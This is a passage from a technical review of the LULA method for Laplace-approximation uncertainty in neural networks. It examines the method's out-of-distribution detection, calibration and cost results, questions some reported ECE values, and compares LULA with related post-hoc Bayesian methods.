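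Outlier exposure was far ahead on SVHN, with an average FPR95 of 1.7%. Its FPR95 was 0.0% when the outliers were CIFAR-10 or LSUN photographs, presumably because these resemble the ImageNet photographs used in its training. It also did much better than LLLA-LULA on CIFAR-100 but worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding LULA improved its results by at most 1.1 points. However, outlier exposure changes how the whole network is trained, so it can't be applied to a finished network without changing the weights.

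### Confidence, and the word "consistently"

LULA lowered average confidence on OOD images more clearly than it improved detection. For plain LA, MMC fell on all four datasets:

| OOD confidence (MMC, %) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DE | 73.8 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 46.8 |
| LA | 78.7 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 53.4 |
| LA-LULA | 46.0 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 41.0 |
| LLLA | 61.0 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
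| LLLA-LULA | 56.9 | 52.1 | 35.1 | 33.1 |
| OE | 35.2 | 18.0 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| OE-LULA | 22.6 | 20.1 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

With LA-LULA, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell by four to five points each on SVHN, LSUN, CIFAR-100 and clothing images, so noise alone does not explain this drop. Its confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by only 0.7 points.

LULA improved the result in 20 of 24 comparisons (three base methods, four datasets and two measures), tied in one and worsened it in three, so Kristiadi and colleagues' claim that it "consistently" improves LA, LLLA and OE is too strong. The three that worsened were the FPR95 of LA on MNIST and the OOD confidence of LLLA and OE on SVHN, which rose from 47.3% to 52.1% for LLLA and from 18.0% to 20.1% for OE.

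The units alone don't easily explain the LLLA result. At a fixed λ, they can only add variance, which should generally lower confidence, but confidence rose on every OOD set and on ordinary SVHN images (from 91.8% to 95.9%). The two versions may therefore differ in something else too, perhaps λ, but the paper doesn't discuss this. Detection improved anyway, because ordinary images still received higher confidence than OOD ones.

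The appendix also states that LULA lowers OOD confidence "without introducing underconfidence" on ordinary data. This holds reasonably well for LA-LULA but not for LLLA-LULA on CIFAR-10, where average confidence on ordinary images is 83.4%, about 12 points below the network's accuracy. With OE-LULA, confidence on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 99.4% to 71.5%.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy barely changed with LA-LULA, falling by 0.1 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.2 on CIFAR-100 and not at all on SVHN. Such small losses are possible because averaging over the Gaussian can occasionally change the predicted class.

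The calibration results need more care. These are the ECE values in the paper, in percent, with an upper limit for the MAP network that follows from its accuracy and average confidence:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAP | 13.8 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| MAP, temperature-scaled | 14.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| DE | 13.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| DE, temperature-scaled | 16.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
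| LA | 12.6 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| LA-LULA | 14.8 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Upper limit for MAP | 0.5 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 38.5 |

Taken at face value, the results show that LULA improved the calibration of LA on three datasets and worsened it on MNIST. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig suggest that the network is almost always right on MNIST, so lowering its confidence makes it underconfident. Temperature scaling, which needs no outliers, beat LA-LULA on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tied with it on MNIST.

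But several of these values are impossible under the standard definition of ECE. In any bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the gap between (1 − accuracy) and (1 − confidence). Neither quantity is negative, so the gap can't exceed their sum. Averaging over the bins, weighted by their share of the images, gives

ECE ≤ (1 − accuracy) + (1 − mean confidence).

The MNIST network has an accuracy of 99.7% and a mean confidence of 99.8%, so its ECE can be at most about 0.5%, however the bins are placed. The reported value is 13.8%. The MAP values for SVHN and CIFAR-10 also exceed their limits. Kristiadi's doctoral thesis contains the same figures. The README in Kristiadi's code repository names the script that produces the table, table_calib.py, but doesn't describe the binning, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Whatever the cause, these numbers are not comparable with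 ECE values from other papers.

A rough check supports the main pattern. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy across a test set is a lower limit on the standard ECE, since gaps in opposite directions can cancel. From LA to LA-LULA, the size of this difference went from 0.0 to 1.3 points on MNIST, from 1.4 to 0.4 on SVHN, from 1.9 to 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100, where overconfidence became underconfidence. For the temperature-scaled MAP network, it was at most 0.2 points on the first three datasets and at most 1.0 on CIFAR-100. LULA therefore probably improved calibration on the three harder datasets, and temperature scaling probably improved it more.

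### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the methods on gradually less familiar images by rotating the MNIST test digits by increasing angles. They plotted ECE, MMC, the log-likelihood of the correct labels and the Brier score, a squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. LA-LULA did better than both LA and the deep ensemble on all four.

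Such a test favours less confident models, because accuracy presumably drops as the digits rotate (an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6), and lower confidence then improves the score on almost any measure. However, in the MNIST experiments LULA lowered confidence much more on Japanese characters (from 70.5% to 34.7%) than on upright digits (from 99.7% to 98.3%).

On CIFAR-10 photographs with five levels of artificial corruption, LULA improved LA on average and came close to the ensemble. At the higher levels it could do better than the ensemble, though the authors call the difference marginal. The concerns about the ECE values may also apply to the ECE curves in these experiments, but not to the log-likelihood or the Brier score.

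### Regression

The appendix covers seven small regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data. The network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and the authors added 50 LULA units. Here they repeated the whole procedure, including training, ten times.

LULA greatly increased the predictive standard deviation on outliers, from 223 to 378 on the Housing data and from 187 to 21,383 on the Wine data. The increase on ordinary test data was mostly small, for example from 1.26 to 1.37 on Housing, but on Concrete the standard deviation rose from 10.4 to 16.9.

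This is a fairly easy test. The authors drew the training and test outliers uniformly from the same cube, with coordinates between −10 and 10, while the ordinary data have unit variance. The units therefore only had to detect the kind of outlier they were trained on, and most of those lie very far from the data.

LULA's log-likelihood on test data stayed close to LA's on most of the datasets. But the plain MAP network had a higher log-likelihood than either on all seven. On this benchmark, the Laplace approximation itself made predictions on ordinary data worse, and LULA did not fix that.

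### The cost

LULA's clearest advantage over ensembles is its speed. Adding 512 units to the WideResNet took about 0.005 seconds, and training them for ten epochs took between 20.9 and 22.9 seconds on a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor. These times are for one size. If all six sizes in the search take about as long, choosing among them takes a little over two minutes, still far less than training a network for 100 epochs. An ensemble of five needs five such training runs, and then has to run all five networks for every prediction. Unlike the ensemble and temperature scaling, LULA needs a set of suitable outliers.

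## Is the result still Bayesian, and how does it compare with other post-hoc methods?

A Laplace approximation should be centered at a peak of the posterior, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Kristiadi and colleagues write the enlarged network's weights as θ̃_MAP and treat them as such a peak, but their formulas imply that the weights are usually not at one. The paper doesn't discuss this, and the argument below is an interpretation of its formulas.

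### Is the enlarged network at a peak?

Take a two-class network and one added unit in the last hidden layer, with activation ĥ and outgoing weight w. By the chain rule, which the proof of Proposition 1(b) also uses, the slope of the loss at w = 0 is

g = Σₙ (pₙ − yₙ) ĥ(xₙ),

where yₙ is the label, 0 or 1. Weight decay adds λw, which is zero at w = 0. Each term of the sum is a prediction error times an activation, and nothing in the construction makes the terms cancel.

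While w = 0, the misfit to the data doesn't depend on the free parameters, but weight decay from the prior still pulls them towards zero with a gradient of λθ̂. That gradient vanishes only if they are all zero, in which case a ReLU unit outputs zero everywhere and adds no variance. So if the prior covers all the weights, a LULA unit that adds variance is never at a peak of the posterior.

A nonzero g would move the centre of the Gaussian. If the loss has curvature h in the direction of w, then near zero it behaves like

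gw + ½hw² = ½h(w + g/h)² + constant.

The variance is 1/h, as in LULA, but the centre is −g/h. In the earlier worked example, one unit output 1 on 32 training inputs at the decision boundary, which gave h = 9. If 16 of those inputs belong to each class, the errors cancel and g = 0. If the split is 18 to 14 in favour of class 1, which would not be unusual, g = −2 and the centre moves to 2/9. At x = 5, where the unit outputs 3, the logit would rise from 4 to 4.67. LULA neglects this shift, which is two thirds of the standard deviation of 1 that the unit adds there. Moving the centre to −g/h would correct this, but it would change the predictions, which LULA is designed to preserve.

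This may matter less in practice. The prior's effect on the free parameters disappears in a last-layer approximation, as in the image experiments, because those parameters then belong to the fixed part of the network. The slope g remains, but it is exactly zero for a unit that is inactive on the training data, such as ReLU(x − 2).

It is also small if the network fits its training data almost perfectly, though small errors can add up over the dataset. A class-1 input with a logit of 7 has an error of 0.0009. If a unit outputs 3 on a thousand such inputs and zero elsewhere, then with λ = 1 the centre moves by 0.30, nearly one standard deviation (0.33).

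The original training also weakens this objection. At the trained weights, the errors weighted by any existing last-layer feature sum to zero, up to a term proportional to λ. A new unit that nearly copies a combination of existing features therefore has a slope close to zero when λ is small. The objection mainly concerns units that respond to the training data in a new way. Measuring g for those units would take one pass over the training set.

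### Choosing the features, or choosing the point?

With the free parameters fixed, the last-layer version has a fairly natural Bayesian interpretation. The logit is the original one plus Σⱼ wⱼĥⱼ(x), and each wⱼ has a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. The free parameters determine which functions are plausible under the prior, so LULA training amounts to choosing a prior. Empirical Bayes also chooses a prior, but it uses only the training data, whereas LULA relies on validation images and outliers. LULA tunes the free parameters in a familiar way, without Bayesian inference over them.

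That reading doesn't apply when the approximation covers all layers. An exact posterior for the enlarged network would average over every value of the free parameters, so training them would have no effect. LULA can work here only because the Laplace Gaussian depends on the point around which one expands the loss. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig exploit this dependence deliberately.

Other researchers regard the same dependence as a defect. It was already a problem for explanations of generalisation based on how flat the loss is around a network's weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that a change of parameters can make one minimum much flatter or sharper than the others without changing any prediction.

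Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, make the same criticism of Laplace approximations. Philipp Hennig co-wrote both this paper and the LULA paper. Roy and colleagues' example uses the same rescaling as Pal and Rai's. In the network f(x) = w₁ReLU(w₂x), halving w₁ and doubling w₂ leaves the output unchanged. Suppose there is one training input, x = 1, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. The Gauss–Newton covariance then gives the output at x = 1 a variance of 0.67 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.81 for (½, 2). The reported uncertainty therefore depends on which of the equivalent weights the optimiser finds. They call it a "fundamental flaw" that approximate posteriors assign different densities to identical functions.

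That slightly overstates what exact inference would do. Under weight decay, the exact posterior density also differs between those two settings, because their squared lengths are 2 and 4.25. But there is only one exact posterior, and its predictions, unlike those of the Laplace approximation, don't depend on where the optimiser stopped.

Roy and colleagues use the idea to explain why linearising the network helps. A large network has many directions in weight space along which the linearised predictions on the training data stay the same. The data don't restrict these directions, so the Gaussian is as wide there as the prior allows. Moving along them harms the real network's predictions on the training data, because the weights that leave those predictions unchanged lie on curved surfaces, while the Gaussian spreads along straight lines. On MNIST, a small convolutional network had an accuracy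 of 92.6% with linearised predictions but only 14.6% when weights sampled from the same Gaussian were put into the real network.

Their remedy, Laplace diffusion, reached 98.7%. It takes many small random steps, recomputing the Gauss–Newton matrix along the way, and moves only in directions that change the training predictions. In a last-layer version, such a method would give no variance to the outgoing weight of a silent LULA unit, since changing that weight changes no training prediction. Strictly fixing the defect would therefore remove the effect of the units that LULA training should favour.

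Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish symmetries from reparametrisations, which this debate tends to conflate. A symmetry takes one setting of the weights to another with the same loss, in the same coordinates. A reparametrisation describes the same network's weights in new coordinates. For example, if we replace a weight θ by ψ = 2θ, the curvature falls from h to h/4, so the Laplace variance rises from 1/h to 4/h. The output's variance stays the same because the output responds only half as strongly to ψ. They show that inconsistencies under reparametrisation disappear in general if one keeps track of the metric, the rule for measuring distances in weight space, and transforms it together with the other quantities.

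Carelessness about this can change the estimated log marginal likelihood, the quantity that empirical Bayes maximises. In one of their tests, rewriting a trained network in another parametrisation lowered the estimate from −212.7 to −227.1 without changing the network's predictions.

LULA is a case of symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work, so their result doesn't count for or against it. An ordinary Laplace approximation already depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent weights, and LULA replaces it with a choice that can be tested on data. This is an improvement for someone who wants useful confidence scores, but it makes things worse for someone who wants the uncertainty to follow from a prior and the training data alone, because the outliers now help determine it.

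### Putting the outliers into the likelihood

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig tried a more orthodox way of using outliers a year later, in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022). They observe that Bayesian networks tend to detect unfamiliar inputs less well than outlier exposure does, and suspect that this is because outlier exposure trains on outliers and Bayesian networks usually don't. They class LULA with earlier work that used OOD data only to tune the hyperparameters of a Laplace approximation, and argue that such data should enter the inference itself.

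They try four ways of doing this. The simplest adds a "none class" to the network. A ten-class classifier gets an eleventh output with its own weights, and every outlier in the training set is labeled 11. The usual classification likelihood then applies to all the data, and the posterior follows from Bayes' rule without a special loss.

The other three methods keep the original classes. The first represents all labels as probability vectors, gives outliers the uniform vector, and uses a Dirichlet likelihood (a distribution over such vectors). The second uses the Dirichlet likelihood only for the outliers. The third turns the outlier exposure loss into a likelihood by including each outlier once with every possible label, which the authors admit is a heuristic.

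The none class did best overall. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD test sets:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LA | 19.4 | 17.1 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| LA with none class | 6.6 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| DE | 10.6 | 10.1 | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| OE | 5.4 | 2.1 | 22.8 | 54.0 |

These are large gains over plain LA, and accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.6% to 76.2% on CIFAR-100. The method doesn't seem to depend entirely on a good collection of photographs. With smoothed noise as the training outliers, it still scored 26.4% on CIFAR-10, although its score on CIFAR-100 rose to 64.5%. On two text classification tasks, FPR95 fell from 100.0% and 96.4% to zero. The none class was less well calibrated than the other three methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, probably because some probability moved to the extra class.

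It is less clear how much the Bayesian part contributes. The Laplace approximation with the outlier exposure likelihood scored 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as outlier exposure alone. Adding a none class to a deep ensemble lowered its scores to 17.0% and 44.4%, better than the Laplace version. The main comparison lacks the natural control, an ordinary network with a none class. The results support the paper's hypothesis that training on outliers explains most of the gap, and also suggest that the Laplace approximation adds little to detection once the network has been trained on outliers.

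The none class scores 20.1% on CIFAR-10 and 47.4% on CIFAR-100 in the 2022 paper, against 22.9% and 68.4% for LLLA-LULA in the 2021 paper, but these results are not directly comparable. The 2022 paper did not include LULA among its baselines, and it used a diagonal approximation over all layers instead of a Kronecker-factored one over the last layer. The deep ensemble's score on CIFAR-10 also differs between the papers, at 47.6% in 2021 and 32.3% in 2022, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The CIFAR-100 gap is probably too large to dismiss. Even so, the none class requires retraining the network with a batch of outliers at every step, which LULA avoids.

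### What other post-hoc methods change

People who can't retrain a network still usually tune λ. In their survey, Daxberger and colleagues briefly mention LULA, alongside Bayesian optimisation, as a recent approach to hyperparameter tuning. They call maximising the marginal likelihood "more principled" than tuning on validation or OOD data. With their library, laplace, users can fit the approximation to a trained network and tune λ in a few lines of code.

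A simpler method raises doubts about whether the curvature helps. *Unveiling Empirical Pathologies of Laplace Approximation for Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2024) drops the data's contribution to the Hessian and keeps only the prior term λI. In a last-layer approximation, every logit then has variance ‖φ(x)‖²/λ, so the uncertainty depends only on the length of the feature vector. The paper compares this method with three standard last-layer approximations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, each with similar ("near") and dissimilar ("far") OOD images. It reports AUROC, the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution image.

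Zhdanov and colleagues count their method, which omits the Hessian, as best in five of six comparisons, and conclude that fitting the Hessian harms OOD detection. The margins are often tiny. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, their method scored 90.0% against 89.5% for the best ordinary version, and one of the five wins is a tie to two decimal places. The Kronecker-factored version, which LULA's image experiments used, came last in all six. On the two CIFAR datasets it matched the plain network's softmax confidence to within 0.03 points, so there the Hessian mostly removed the approximation's benefit rather than making detection worse than the plain network's. On the ImageNet subset, plain softmax confidence beat every Laplace variant, including theirs.

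They did not test LULA, but the finding is relevant to it. For a unit that is inactive on the training data, the added variance is ĥ(x)²/λ with or without the Hessian. Such a unit is in effect a small trained outlier detector, and the Laplace formula adds its squared output to the variance of the logits. The curvature matters only for units that also respond to training data. The 2021 experiments don't show how much of LULA's benefit comes from each kind of unit.

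Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, reach a similar kind of uncertainty without outliers. If one fits a quadratic with three coefficients to two points, one combination of the coefficients remains free, and changing it leaves both fitted points where they are. A network with more weights than training outputs has many such directions. They make up the null space of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Miani and colleagues put all the variance there and none elsewhere:

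N( θ_MAP, α⁻¹UUᵀ ).

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, and α acts as the prior precision. The linearised network has zero variance on every training input. In a network with one output, a new input has positive variance if its gradient is not a linear combination of the training gradients. The ordinary Laplace approximation leaves some variance on the training inputs too.

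The outgoing weight of a silent LULA unit is also a null-space direction, and with α = λ the null-space posterior would give it the same variance, 1/λ. Miani and colleagues use the null-space directions the network already has, across all layers, but their method cannot favour those that respond to a particular sort of outlier. LULA adds a few directions and trains them to respond to such outliers. Adding directions helps most in a last-layer approximation because, with only a few hundred features and tens of thousands of training images, there is usually little or no null space.

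Their method is also practical on fairly large models, and they report results on vision transformers with 28 million parameters. A matrix with one row for every weight would be far too big to store, so they project random vectors onto the null space one batch of data at a time and repeat until the result converges. The zero-variance guarantee makes sense only when labels contain little noise, as is typical of image datasets. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), presents the null-space Gaussian as an exact posterior, under Bayesian assumptions that Miani concedes are "arguably extreme". LULA's enlarged network has no comparable derivation.

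Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, skip the weight posterior, so they don't have to choose which weights to expand around. They take the model's prediction for a new input, add it to the training data as if someone had observed it, and refit. The changes in the log-likelihood, the log-prior and the curvature at the new optimum give an approximate probability for the prediction. A large change in the fit signals high uncertainty. Since refitting for each input would be slow, they also derive an approximation that avoids it. They report better calibration than classical Laplace approximations, but they study only regression, so they have no results to compare with LULA's on image classification.

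| Method | What it changes | Does it need outliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning λ, as in Daxberger and colleagues | One number that scales the prior | Optional |
| LULA | Adds hidden units and trains their incoming weights | Yes |
| Prior only, Zhdanov and colleagues | Drops the data curvature | No |
| Laplace diffusion, Roy and colleagues | Recomputes the curvature along a random path | No |
| Null-space posterior, Miani and colleagues | Allows only directions that keep training predictions | No |
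| Self-supervised Laplace, Rodemann and colleagues | Scores a prediction by refitting on it | No |
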